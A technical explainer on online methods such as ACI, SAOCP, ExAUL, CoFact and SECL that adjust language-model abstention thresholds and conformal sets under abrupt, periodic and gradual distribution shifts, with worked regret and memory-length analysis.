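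Repeating a test with new draws shows how much the result depends on chance. If a system with a fixed threshold answers 15,000 questions and gets 10% wrong on average, its selective risk will typically vary by about a quarter of a percentage point between trials. Much larger differences come from something else, such as the method's own random choices. Each trial draws 15,000 of the same 79,000 Natural Questions, so an average question appears in about 19 of the 100 trials, and the trials aren't independent samples. The spread between trials also doesn't show how the method would do on a different pair of datasets.

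Questions can also repeat within a stream. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they put questions back after drawing them for their 30,000-question streams. If they did, about 1,300 of the 15,000 draws from Natural Questions would be repeats. For a much longer test, with 1.5 million questions from each dataset, they say they repeated the datasets, so each Natural Questions item appeared about 19 times. That stream of 3 million questions contains no more than 172,000 different ones. A method that adjusts only a threshold can't recognize a repeated question, so repeats give it no direct advantage, but they would help a method that learned from the wording of the questions.

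## How do the tested methods adjust as questions arrive?

The methods researchers test on these streams differ mainly in what they carry over from one question to the next. A method may carry over a single number, a running score for each of 1,000 thresholds, or a change to the language model itself. How it behaves when the dataset changes depends largely on how long old questions keep affecting what it carries over.

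### Fixed thresholds, regret and feedback

A method with a fixed threshold uses no information from earlier questions. Lee and colleagues use the simplest case as a baseline, a threshold of 0, at which the model never abstains. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 then gets 28.2% wrong and Llama-3.1-8B gets 44.8% wrong.

Fixed thresholds also provide the usual yardstick for methods that move. The tester gives each question a loss, which is a number that is higher for worse outcomes. After the stream ends, the tester works out what each threshold would have lost in total if it had stayed in place throughout, and picks the best one. Regret is the difference between the method's total loss and that threshold's:

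$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{loss}_t(\text{threshold used at } t) \; - \; \min_{\tau} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{loss}_t(\tau)$$

If a method's losses total 2,500 and the best fixed threshold's total 2,300, the method's regret is 200. Regret can be negative, because a method that changes its threshold at the right moments can beat every fixed one. But low regret doesn't show that a method has adapted, because a method that happened to use the best fixed threshold throughout would have zero regret.

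Methods also differ in the feedback they need. Full feedback indicates after every question whether the model's answer was right, even if the user only saw "I don't know". Partial feedback covers only the answers shown to the user. A tester with reference answers can supply full feedback, but users can supply only partial feedback because they can't rate answers they never saw.

### Adaptive conformal inference

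Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a very simple rule for adjusting prediction sets. Where the ordinary method keeps its cut-off at the 90th percentile and so allows 10% of sets to miss, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses a working allowance, α_t, and changes it after every question:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

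Here α is the share of misses the user will accept, err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the allowance, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the allowance slightly. With α = 0.1 and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, the first few rounds might go like this:

| Question | Allowance | Percentile used as cut-off | Correct answer in the set? | Change |
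|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90.00 | Yes | +0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 89.95 | Yes | +0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.1010 | 89.90 | No | −0.0045 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 90.35 | | |

Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the allowance stays level when one set in ten misses. If it falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. The allowance can therefore never go more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the changes over T questions then gives the guarantee:

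$$\left|\text{miss rate} - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the settings above and 30,000 questions, the right-hand side is 0.006, so between 9.4% and 10.6% of sets miss, whatever the order of the questions. The guarantee is much weaker over a short stretch. In a block of 3,000 questions, the allowance may start at the wrong end of its range, and the same argument gives a limit of 0.067, so nearly 17% of the sets in that block could miss.

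The guarantee also doesn't require the sets to be useful. A system that gave nine sets containing every possible answer and then one empty set would miss exactly 10% of the time.

A larger step size makes ACI respond faster but also makes the allowance jump around more. Gibbs and Candès analyze a simplified case without random fluctuation, in which the gap between the actual and target miss rates shrinks by a constant proportion at each question. If the miss rate changes by the same amount as the allowance, the gap halves about every 140 questions with a step size of 0.005, and about every 1,400 with a step size of 0.0005. Their theory suggests a larger step when the best allowance changes more from one question to the next, but users wouldn't normally know in advance how large those changes will be.

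ACI was tested on the volatility of 12 stocks, with coverage measured over windows of 500 trading days. The paper shows four stocks for which a fixed allowance clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on these four stayed within the range that chance alone would produce with a constant 10% miss rate, and it also did well on the other eight.

ACI doesn't control selective risk, because it counts misses among all questions, not just those the system answers. It also needs full feedback. A similar rule could adjust an abstention threshold, raising it after each wrong answer and lowering it slightly after each right one. With partial feedback, however, a run of wrong answers could push the threshold above every score. The system would then answer nothing, receive no feedback and never lower the threshold.

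### Combining long and short memories

Any single step size is a compromise, since a stream may be stable for 10,000 questions and then change suddenly. In a 2022 follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès run several copies of ACI with different step sizes. The combined method gives more weight to copies that have recently done well, so the user doesn't have to choose one step size in advance.

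Bhatnagar and colleagues' method, Strongly Adaptive Online Conformal Prediction (SAOCP), instead starts a new learner at every question. Each learner adjusts its own cut-off as further questions arrive and stops after a set lifetime. Learners that start at odd-numbered questions have the shortest lifetime. Those that start at a multiple of 2 last at least twice as long, those at a multiple of 4 at least four times as long, and so on. SAOCP's cut-off is a weighted average of the active learners' cut-offs, with more weight on learners that have performed better.

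If a stream switches from dataset A to dataset B at question 15,001, learners that start after the switch adjust only to questions from B. They can take over from the older learners if their cut-offs work better. This design also lets Bhatnagar and colleagues limit regret over every stretch of the stream as well as over the whole. Like ACI, both methods adjust prediction sets and require the correct answer after every question.

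### How ExAUL scores 1,000 thresholds

Lee and colleagues designed their method, ExAUL, for abstention with partial feedback. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and lowers the weights of those that do badly. To judge them, it uses a loss that combines abstention with excess risk:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a + \lambda d}{1+\lambda}$$

If the system abstains, a is 1 and d equals the target α. If it answers, a is 0, and d is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The number λ sets how heavily risk counts compared with abstention. Lee and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of questions, or about 173 for a stream of 30,000. With a target of 10%, there are three possible losses:

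| Outcome | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system shows a right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The system abstains | 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| The system shows a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0.994 |

Under this loss, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of error is below α + 1/λ, which is about 10.6% here. This is stricter than the target itself because the limit applies to each group of answers separately, while selective risk is an average in which good answers can make up for bad ones. In the invented example from the first section, the system could answer everything on the easy set A with 9.4% errors. But the answers with medium scores on A are wrong 15% of the time, so the threshold with the lowest loss allows only answers with high scores, which cuts selective risk to 2% and the answer rate to 70%. The same threshold has the lowest loss on the hard set B, so ExAUL would not need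 to change its threshold between the two sets to minimize the loss.

At every question, ExAUL goes through these steps:

1. Draw one threshold at random, with probability proportional to its weight. All weights are equal at the start.
2. Get the model's answer and its confidence score. Show the answer if the score is at or above the drawn threshold.
3. If the user saw the answer, collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
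4. Work out the loss for every threshold that would have led to the same decision.
5. Divide that loss by the combined probability of those thresholds plus a small constant, about 0.0076 in a stream of 30,000. The result is the estimated loss.
6. Multiply the weight of each of those thresholds by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is the learning rate, about 0.015. Leave the other weights alone.

In the fourth step, the system can use one user rating to estimate the loss for hundreds of thresholds. Suppose the first answer scores 0.85. Of the 1,000 thresholds, 850 are no higher than that, so the system would have shown this answer with any of them. If it draws one of these and the user gives a thumbs-down, it assigns all 850 the loss for a wrong answer. The estimated loss is 0.994/0.858, or 1.16, and each of their weights falls by about 1.7%. After a thumbs-up, the loss is 0 and the weights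 stay the same.

If the system draws one of the other 150 thresholds, it abstains and gets no information about the answer. All 150 would have abstained, so each has an estimated loss of 0.105/0.158, or 0.67, and their weights fall by about 1%. The division makes each observation count for more because the system would draw one of these thresholds only 15% of the time. The small constant keeps a very rare draw from changing the weights too much.

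This also prevents ExAUL from getting stuck abstaining, as the ACI-style rule could. If ExAUL abstains on every question, its strict thresholds keep losing weight until it draws a looser one and gets feedback again.

Lee and colleagues call the sharing of feedback between thresholds "feedback unlocking". To measure its value, they compared ExAUL with a standard method, Exp3-IX, that updates only the threshold it drew, and with one that gets full feedback and can update all 1,000 thresholds every time. These are the selective risks over 30,000 questions from Natural Questions, with no shift and a target of 20%:

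| Model | No abstention | Exp3-IX | ExAUL | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 24.6% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.8% | 34.4% | 19.9% | 17.2% |

Only Exp3-IX missed the target. Full feedback led to lower risk than ExAUL, but this isn't necessarily an improvement, because both met the target and full feedback may have led the system to abstain more.

ExAUL sets each threshold's weight from the sum of its estimated losses since the first question, and old losses count as much as recent ones. Suppose that in an abrupt stream of 30,000 questions, threshold X loses 0.02 less per question than threshold Y on the first dataset and 0.02 more on the second. At the switch, X's total loss is 300 lower than Y's, and the system draws X about 95 times as often as Y. Halfway through the second dataset, X's total is still 150 lower, and the system draws it about ten times as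 often. The two totals become equal only at the last question.

The switch happens sooner if X loses more on the second dataset than it gained on the first. That is likely when questions get harder, because the penalty for a wrong answer is almost ten times the penalty for an abstention. When questions get easier, the opposite is likely, and a strict threshold may stay ahead for a long time.

### What the regret bound guarantees

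Lee and colleagues prove a limit on ExAUL's regret that holds for any sequence of questions, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing how the system handled the earlier ones. With H thresholds and T questions, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{regret} \leq 4\sqrt{T \ln H} + \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{T}{\ln H}}\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, ExAUL's limit is about 2,070, or 0.069 per question. The limit for Exp3-IX is over 40,000, which guarantees nothing, because no loss is greater than 1 and so the total can't exceed 30,000. Full feedback lowers the limit to about 530. Lee and colleagues point out that ExAUL's limit grows with T and H at the same rate as the one for full feedback, but for 30,000 questions it is still about four times as large.

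The next step converts regret into selective risk. Let the violation be the number of wrong answers above the permitted number, so that 1,200 wrong answers out of 10,000, with a target of 10%, make a violation of 200. One of the 1,000 thresholds always abstains and has a violation of zero, so the threshold with the smallest violation has zero or less. If ExAUL's regret is low, its total loss isn't much higher than that threshold's. Because λ is large, most of the loss comes from risk, so its violation can't be much higher either. In full:

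$$\text{violation} \leq \frac{\text{number of answers} + (1+\lambda)\times\text{regret}}{\lambda}$$

Dividing by the number of answers turns the violation into excess selective risk. For the same 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds,

$$\text{selective risk} - \alpha \leq 0.0058 + \frac{0.0693}{\text{answer rate}}$$

The permitted excess is thus roughly 0.075 divided by the answer rate, which is large beside a target of 0.10:

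| Answer rate | Permitted excess | Highest selective risk with a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.075 | 17.5% |
| 50% | 0.144 | 24.4% |
| 25% | 0.283 | 38.3% |

A system that answers half the questions could therefore have an error rate of 24.4% without breaking the guarantee. GPT-5.4 has an error rate of only 28.2% on Natural Questions when it never abstains. The stream would need about 6 million questions to bring the permitted excess down to 0.01 at the same answer rate.

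Lee and colleagues measured selective risks much closer to the target than the bound guarantees, which is unsurprising because the bound has to hold for the worst possible sequence. On streams of 30,000 questions, though, the evidence for ExAUL is those measurements rather than the bound.

### Reweighting labelled examples without new labels

Systems often get no feedback on whether their answers were right. For this case, *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples from before the stream and observes only how the questions change. It splits each response into separate claims, scores them and removes those that score below a cut-off, rather than withholding the whole response. It sets a target for the share of responses that still contain at least one false claim.

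To set the cut-off, CoFact starts with calibration responses whose claims are already labelled. For each response, it finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. If a response's two false claims score 0.3 and 0.6, the cut-off has to be just above 0.6. With a target of 10%, the ordinary method then uses roughly the 90th percentile of these cut-offs for all new responses.

Like Lin and colleagues' method, CoFact gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current questions, but it updates the weights with each question. The weights are density ratios, which estimate how much more common a kind of example is now than it was in the calibration data. Suppose a cut-off of 0.5 is enough for 90% of biographies of famous people, but biographies of obscure people need 0.8. As more users ask about obscure people, the weighted percentile moves from near 0.5 towards 0.8.

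CoFact keeps these estimates up to date by combining several learners with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 questions and so on. A learner restarts from the current combined estimate when its lifetime ends. Short-lived learners can respond quickly to a sudden change, and long-lived ones can use more data when the mix of questions is stable.

Hu and colleagues prove that the average error rate approaches the target as the stream and the calibration set grow, though more slowly when the mix of questions changes a lot. The proof assumes that the chance of error for a given prompt and response never changes, so CoFact, like other reweighting methods, corrects only for changes in the mix of questions.

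The simulated streams had 2,000 questions and used four patterns of change. On medical questions, CoFact left between 89.4% and 90.0% of responses free of false claims, against a target of 90%, while the ordinary cut-off left about 81% to 83% free of them. CoFact kept fewer claims, about 72% compared with 91% for the ordinary cut-off.

Following the shift may not explain all of this improvement. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that estimated one fixed set of weights from all the test questions in advance. On a stream whose mix differed from the calibration data but never changed, that version reached 85.9% and CoFact reached 90.4%. CoFact had no changes to follow in that stream, so something else must have made its cut-off stricter.

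Hu and colleagues also report that ACI was very sensitive to its step size, even with the correct labels. On a stream of medical questions that changed gradually, a step size of 0.01 left 98.6% of responses free of false claims but kept only 13% of the claims. Under the published rule, so few errors would have raised the allowance from 0.1 to above 1 about halfway through the stream, and the filter would have kept every claim from then on. Their baseline may therefore have differed from ACI as Gibbs and Candès defined it.

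### Updating the model when a detector signals a change

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, also avoid correctness labels, but they update the language model instead of a threshold. Their method, SECL, trains the model to state its confidence more accurately, using the difference between two ways of measuring confidence. A model may give 90% as its confidence in an answer but assign a much lower probability to "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The second figure is often better calibrated.

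SECL first has to detect a change, which it does by tracking entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It adds up how far entropy exceeds its running average plus a tolerance of 0.05, and raises an alarm when this sum rises more than 3 above its lowest point. If entropy jumped by 0.25 and the average stayed the same, each question would add 0.20, and the alarm would go off after 16 questions. The formula responds only to a rise in entropy, so it might miss a switch to questions on which the model spreads its probability less.

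After an alarm, SECL goes through the next 50 questions as follows:

1. The model answers and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. The original version of the model, without any updates, judges whether the answer is true. It also judges several alternative answers, because models tend to approve whatever answer they are shown. SECL converts these judgements into a relative confidence in the first answer.
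3. If the two figures are more than one point apart on the ten-point scale, SECL trains the model to move its stated confidence towards the second figure. The target for each update is at most 0.075 away from the current confidence.

If the model's stated value is 0.85 and the check gives 0.35, the new target is 0.775. Training changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.01–0.02% of the model's size. These changes accumulate through the stream, and SECL never resets them.

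Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions, 500 each on mathematics, general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions, in that order. They then ran the four sets in reverse order. The table shows expected calibration error for both orders and AUROC for the original order.

| Model | Calibration error before | With SECL, original order | With SECL, reverse order | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL |
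|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

SECL reduced calibration error by 56–78% when the question sets came in their original order, but by only 16–60% in reverse. Hedna and colleagues describe it as robust to the order because it improved calibration in both cases. But for the larger Llama model, the error was more than twice as high in reverse order as in the original. What the model learns on one set carries over to the next, so the order of the sets affects its confidence on each. Hedna and colleagues chose their settings through experiments that mainly used the original order, which may make the results for that order look better.

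For abstention, the fall in AUROC matters more than the improvement in calibration. SECL made three of the four models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The True/False check that SECL learns from had a higher AUROC than SECL on every model, with values from 0.650 to 0.718. Using that check directly might work better in a system that only needs to select which questions to answer, although it takes about six passes through the model per question, compared with 1.8 to 4.6 for SECL.

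SECL also depends on the check being better calibrated than the confidence the model states. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the check with agreement among ten sampled answers, the smaller Llama model's calibration error rose to 0.432, far worse than with no training. The same model's error also rose from 0.050 to 0.114 when SECL used 20 questions after each alarm instead of 50, so the method may not suit streams that change very often. Hedna and colleagues didn't measure selective risk, and a system using SECL would still need a threshold for abstaining.

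### Memory, feedback and guarantees compared

| Method | What it remembers | Feedback during the stream | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Nothing from the stream | None | To meet the target, if the new questions are like those used to set the threshold |
| ACI | One working allowance, along with earlier scores | The correct answer to every question | A miss rate close to the target over a long stream |
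| SAOCP | Cut-offs from learners with different lifetimes | The correct answer to every question | Limited regret over every stretch of the stream |
| 1,000 weighted thresholds with full feedback | Each threshold's total loss since the start | Whether every answer was right, including those not shown | Selective risk close to the target over a long stream, if the system answers often enough |
| ExAUL | Each threshold's estimated total loss since the start | Whether each answer it showed was right | The same as with full feedback, but with a looser limit |
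| CoFact | Labelled examples from before the stream and an estimate of the current mix | None | An average rate of responses with false claims close to the target, if similar responses keep the same chance of error |
| SECL | All changes to the model's weights so far | None | No guarantee |

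## What does each kind of shift stress?

The same questions can be hard for a method in different ways, depending on their order. After an abrupt shift, the method must discard what it learned from the first dataset. On a periodic stream it must do this repeatedly, sometimes before it has finished adjusting to the last change. On a gradual stream the best threshold keeps moving, so the method is always a little behind. How well a method copes depends largely on how long old questions keep influencing it, and a very simple model shows why.

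### A tracker with one setting

Suppose a method is trying to follow an ideal value, such as the best threshold for the current questions. After each question, it closes a fixed fraction g of the distance:

$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + g \times (\text{ideal value} - \text{old value})$$

If the tracker starts at 0, the ideal value is 1, and g is 0.1, the tracker moves to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Each question's influence is multiplied by 1 − g with every later question, so the tracker has a memory of roughly 1/g questions. The simplified version of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) that Gibbs and Candès analysed behaves this way, and their step size of 0.005 gives it a memory of about 200 questions.

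The table compares trackers with two memory lengths on streams of 30,000 questions. The longer memory is as long as the stream, so the tracker that uses it forgets very little. The "gap" is the distance between the ideal values for the two datasets.

| Stream | What is compared | Memory of 1,000 | Memory of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Share of the gap left 15,000 questions after the change | Almost none | 61% |
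| Periodic, blocks of 3,000 | Share of the gap covered in each swing | 91% | 5% |
| Gradual | Distance behind at the end, as a share of the gap | 3% | 63% |

### Abrupt shift: a burst of errors that fades

After a jump, the share of the gap that remains k questions later is

$$(1-g)^k$$

With a memory of 1,000, half the gap closes after about 690 questions and 95% after about 3,000. With a memory of 30,000, half the gap would take about 20,800 questions to close, but the stream ends after 15,000.

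Adding up the remaining gap over all later questions gives 1/g, the length of the memory, which we can use to estimate how many extra errors a jump causes. Suppose that using the old threshold on the new questions adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, and that this excess shrinks in proportion to the gap. A tracker with a memory of 1,000 then makes about 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 extra errors in total. One with a memory of 30,000 makes about 1,180 before the stream ends.

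In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) tested different memory lengths after a real change of tasks. MARGIN is a method for combining answers from several language models whose stated confidence is unreliable. It keeps running averages of each model's accuracy and stated confidence, separately for low, medium and high confidence, and corrects new confidence scores using the ratio of accuracy to confidence. If a model's stated confidence averages 90% and it is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.67. Each new outcome normally gets a weight of 4%, so the memory is about 25 answers. The experiments measured calibration rather than abstention, and most involved writing programs rather than answering questions.

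In one test, nine models attempted 164 short programming tasks from HumanEval and then 144 harder ones from BigCodeBench. The models were far too confident on the harder tasks, where their uncorrected calibration error was 0.668. MARGIN carried over its corrections from the first set, kept updating them, and had an error of 0.130. Three alternatives that relied on each model's last 200 answers had errors of 0.41 to 0.44. Each model gave only about 130 usable answers to the new tasks, so its last 200 still included answers to the old tasks when the test ended.

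Armstrong also varied the weight given to each new outcome. The tracker model predicts the results fairly well if we assume that the gap starts at 0.668 and average what is left of it over 132 answers:

| Weight of each new outcome | Memory, in answers | Error predicted by the tracker | Error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

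The prediction is rough because it leaves out the three confidence levels and assumes that the corrections learned on HumanEval barely changed the scores. It is too optimistic for the shortest memory, probably because an average over so few answers is noisy.

MARGIN did less well when it started on BigCodeBench with no history. In a test with 18 models, four of the five alternatives had errors 0.04 to 0.09 lower. One possible reason is that MARGIN's running averages start from an initial guess and have to move away from it, as they would after a shift. A method that averages the last 200 answers has no initial guess, so after three answers it averages those three. Armstrong warns that the experiment doesn't show whether differences in forgetting caused the result.

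The only question-answering test moved from 189 science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 200 business questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder collection with up to ten options per question. MARGIN's calibration error was 0.029. Four of the five alternatives had errors between 0.069 and 0.074. The fifth, a logistic correction updated after every answer, had an error of 0.032, too close to MARGIN's to separate the two. The subject, difficulty and number of options all changed together, so the test can't show which change mattered.

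These results relied on feedback for every model's answer. When Armstrong supplied feedback only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, MARGIN's error on BigCodeBench rose by 0.30 to 0.34. An abstaining system with partial feedback has a similar problem because it learns only from the answers it shows. If it answers 40% of questions, a memory of 1,000 answers covers 2,500 questions, and recovery from a jump takes 2.5 times as long as with full feedback.

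A method can also get its average back on target by becoming more cautious about everything. Lai and Raskutti (2026) simulated this in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, using time series rather than questions. Each value was 0.8 times the previous one plus random noise, until the factor changed abruptly to −0.8 halfway through 1,500 observations. The forecasting rule, which was fitted to early data, kept using 0.8, so after the change its forecasts were wrong by 1.6 times the previous value, plus noise. The typical forecast error rose from 1 to about 2.9.

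The intervals were meant to contain the next value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction, using the last 200 errors, recovered slowly and covered 86.9% of values over the whole test, with an average interval width of 7.4. ACI covered 90.0%, mainly by widening its intervals everywhere, to an average of 7.9. But wide intervals were needed only when the previous value was far from zero. Lai and Raskutti's own method gives more weight to errors made at similar previous values and adjusts its level as ACI does. It covered 90.1% with substantially narrower intervals.

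An abstention threshold has the same limitation as ACI in this simulation. Raising it applies a stricter standard to every question, including familiar ones the model was already answering well.

### Periodic shift: no time to settle

On a periodic stream, the tracker starts towards one ideal value and has to turn back at the end of the block. Suppose the ideal value alternates between 0 and 1 in blocks of P questions, and let r be the share of a gap left after one block, (1 − g)^P. Once the pattern repeats, the tracker moves back and forth between r/(1 + r) and 1/(1 + r). The distance it covers is

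$$\frac{1-r}{1+r} \approx \tanh\left(\frac{gP}{2}\right)$$

With blocks of 3,000 and a memory of 1,000, r is about 0.05, so the tracker moves between 0.05 and 0.95. It is close to the ideal value by the end of each block, but its distance from that value still averages 30% of the gap over the whole block. With a memory of 30,000, r is about 0.90 and the tracker moves only between 0.475 and 0.525, so it uses nearly the same unsuitable value for both datasets. To cover half of the gap, it would need a memory shorter than about 2,700.

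The long-memory tracker is also slow to reach this compromise. If it starts at the ideal value for the first dataset, it has moved only about 63% of the way to the middle after 30,000 questions, so its results on the stream depend partly on where it started.

When the questions switch repeatedly, an abstention method alternates between giving too many wrong answers and abstaining needlessly. A method that settles between these extremes makes both kinds of error throughout the stream.

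Bhatnagar and colleagues tested prediction sets on a stream of this kind, the "sudden" stream of photographs described earlier, which switched every 500 images. With blocks this short, a tracker would need a memory of less than about 450 images to cover half the gap. They compared methods with very different memories:

- Ordinary conformal prediction takes its cut-off from all past images, so every old image counts as much as a new one.
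- A weighted version gives recent images more influence.
- Two methods combine copies of an ACI-style rule with different step sizes.
- SF-OGD runs a single such rule, with steps that shrink as its past updates accumulate.
- SAOCP, described above, keeps starting new learners with different lifetimes.

SAOCP and SF-OGD stayed closest to the 90% coverage target over windows of 100 images, especially where the images changed. Prediction sets were similar in size for every method except ordinary conformal prediction, so larger sets don't explain the better coverage. SAOCP had slightly better local coverage than SF-OGD on a 200-class photograph dataset. On a 1,000-class dataset their coverage was similar, and SAOCP tended to give smaller sets. Differences of a few points in a single window mean little, because coverage over 100 images typically varies by 3 points even if the true rate is 90%.

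### Gradual shift: a small error that never goes away

On a ramp, the ideal value moves by some amount s with every question. The tracker can keep up only if it moves just as fast, and it moves by g times its distance from the ideal value. Its lag therefore settles at

$$\text{lag} = \frac{s}{g}$$

A tracker with a memory of 1,000 questions uses the value that was ideal about 1,000 questions earlier. If the ramp fills a stream of 30,000 questions, this lag is 3% of the gap between A's ideal value and B's. With a memory of 30,000, the lag is still growing when the stream ends. By then the ideal value has reached B's, but the tracker has moved only 37% of the way there from A's.

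In the invented example from the first section, a system that answers everything is wrong 9.4% of the time on A and 29.6% on B. By the end of a gradual stream, an estimate of that error rate would be about 0.7 points too low with a memory of 1,000 questions and nearly 13 points too low with a memory of 30,000.

The best threshold may still move in steps when the mix of questions changes smoothly. With the three score levels in this example, it changes only twice, so a method that adjusts only its threshold would need to make two jumps, some distance apart, instead of adjusting gradually. With finer score levels, the best threshold moves more gradually.

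Gradual shift is particularly hard for methods that act only after detecting a change. SECL, for example, moves towards an alarm only while entropy is more than 0.05 above its running average. If the rise of 0.25 in the earlier example took 30,000 questions instead of happening at once, a running average with a memory of 1,000 would lag behind entropy by only about 0.008. This is well within the 0.05 tolerance, so the rise would not set off the alarm. A smaller tolerance would catch slower changes but also cause more false alarms.

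The "gradual" image stream that Bhatnagar and colleagues used doesn't really test this lag, because its corruption level rose in jumps. The methods differed less on it than on the alternating stream. The clearest failure came at the first jump, where the ideal set size changed most. There, the methods that combine several step sizes, and the one that weights recent images more, had worse coverage than SAOCP and SF-OGD.

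### The price of a short memory

So far a short memory has looked better on every stream, because the tracker could see the ideal value. A real method sees only whether each answer was right or wrong, and has to average many such results to estimate an error rate. With a memory of M answers, the typical random error in that estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2M}}$$

Here σ measures how much individual results vary, and it is 0.3 when the true error rate is 10%. The typical error is then 0.1 percentage points with a memory of 30,000 answers, 0.7 with a memory of 1,000, and 2.1 with a memory of 100. Even on a stream that never changes, a short-memory method keeps moving its threshold in response to chance variation.

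The best memory balances this noise against the delay in responding to change. Suppose a tracker starts at the correct value and we want to minimize the average squared error of its estimate. If the error rate changes by G at each of J jumps in a stream of T questions, the best memory is approximately

$$M = \frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{\frac{T}{J}}$$

For a ramp with slope s, it is

$$M = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{4s^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

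In the invented example, G is 0.202 when the system answers everything, and σ is about 0.39. The best memories for 30,000 questions are then quite different:

| Stream | Best memory, in questions | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 330 | 2.1 points |
| Periodic, blocks of 3,000 | 110 | 3.7 points |
| Gradual | 940 | 1.1 points |

By this measure, the periodic stream is the hardest and the gradual one the easiest, even though all three contain the two datasets in equal parts. The memory of 940, if chosen on the gradual stream and then used on the periodic one, would give a typical error of about 7 points, twice the lowest error possible there. Comparing methods on only one shape may therefore mostly show which methods have settings that happen to suit it.

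### Why exponential weights are slow to change their minds

ExAUL and its full-feedback counterpart don't have a memory of fixed length, because old losses count as much as recent ones. If X and Y are two thresholds and η is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{\text{chance of drawing X}}{\text{chance of drawing Y}} = e^{\eta\,(\text{Y's total loss} - \text{X's total loss})}$$

Suppose X loses d₁ less than Y on each of the first n questions. By then it has a lead of n × d₁. If the questions change and Y now loses d₂ less per question, Y catches up after

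$$n \times \frac{d_1}{d_2} \text{ questions}$$

When the two advantages are equal, the method takes as many questions to reverse its preference as it took to form it. A larger learning rate makes the preference stronger in both directions but doesn't make it reverse sooner or later. Unlike this method, a tracker has a recovery time that doesn't depend on how long the earlier dataset lasted.

With equal advantages, the threshold that suits the second dataset doesn't get ahead at any point on any of the three balanced streams. Using the earlier figures, an advantage of 0.02 per question and ExAUL's learning rate for 30,000 questions, X's lead develops as follows:

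| Stream | When X's lead is largest | How much likelier X then is than Y | When the two are level again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | At the change | 95 times | At the end of the stream |
| Periodic, starting with X's dataset | At the end of each of its blocks | 2.5 times | At the end of each block of Y's dataset |
| Gradual | Halfway | 10 times | At the end of the stream |

On the abrupt stream, the method comes to draw one threshold much more often than the other, and it keeps doing so after the dataset changes. On the periodic stream, it never strongly favors either threshold, so it draws both fairly often, whichever dataset the questions come from.

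Under ExAUL's loss, the advantages are rarely equal. Suppose a loose threshold shows a group of answers that a strict one withholds, and this group makes up the same share of both datasets. If 5% of these answers are wrong on the easy dataset, the loose threshold's loss is about 0.056 lower per answer. If 30% are wrong on the hard dataset, the strict threshold's loss is about 0.193 lower. After 15,000 easy questions, the strict threshold therefore needs about 4,300 hard ones to catch up in total loss, while after 15,000 hard questions the loose threshold would need about 52,000 easy ones, far more than the stream contains.

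A system that is slow to adjust to easier questions keeps declining some of them needlessly. Selective risk doesn't count these abstentions, and they don't produce extra wrong answers.

One remedy is to shrink the old totals slightly before adding each new loss, which gives the method a fixed memory like the tracker's. With a memory of 1,000 questions and equal advantages, the preference would reverse after about 690 questions instead of 15,000. But the lead could never exceed 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, so X would be at most 1.35 times as likely as Y at ExAUL's learning rate. Restoring a strong preference would require a higher learning rate, which would also make the method react more to chance.

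### Results on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MedQA

Lee and colleagues plotted cumulative risk for the twelve balanced tests described earlier. Cumulative risk lags, so a visible rise in their curves means that recent risk has risen much more.

When GPT-5.4 answered TriviaQA questions first, the risk of the baseline Exp3-IX rose sharply once Natural Questions replaced them. Lee and colleagues describe the same pattern on the abrupt, periodic and gradual streams, and report that ExAUL controlled risk on all three. On the abrupt streams, they varied the target and found that ExAUL's final risk mostly followed it. Average regret rose after the shifts much as risk did.

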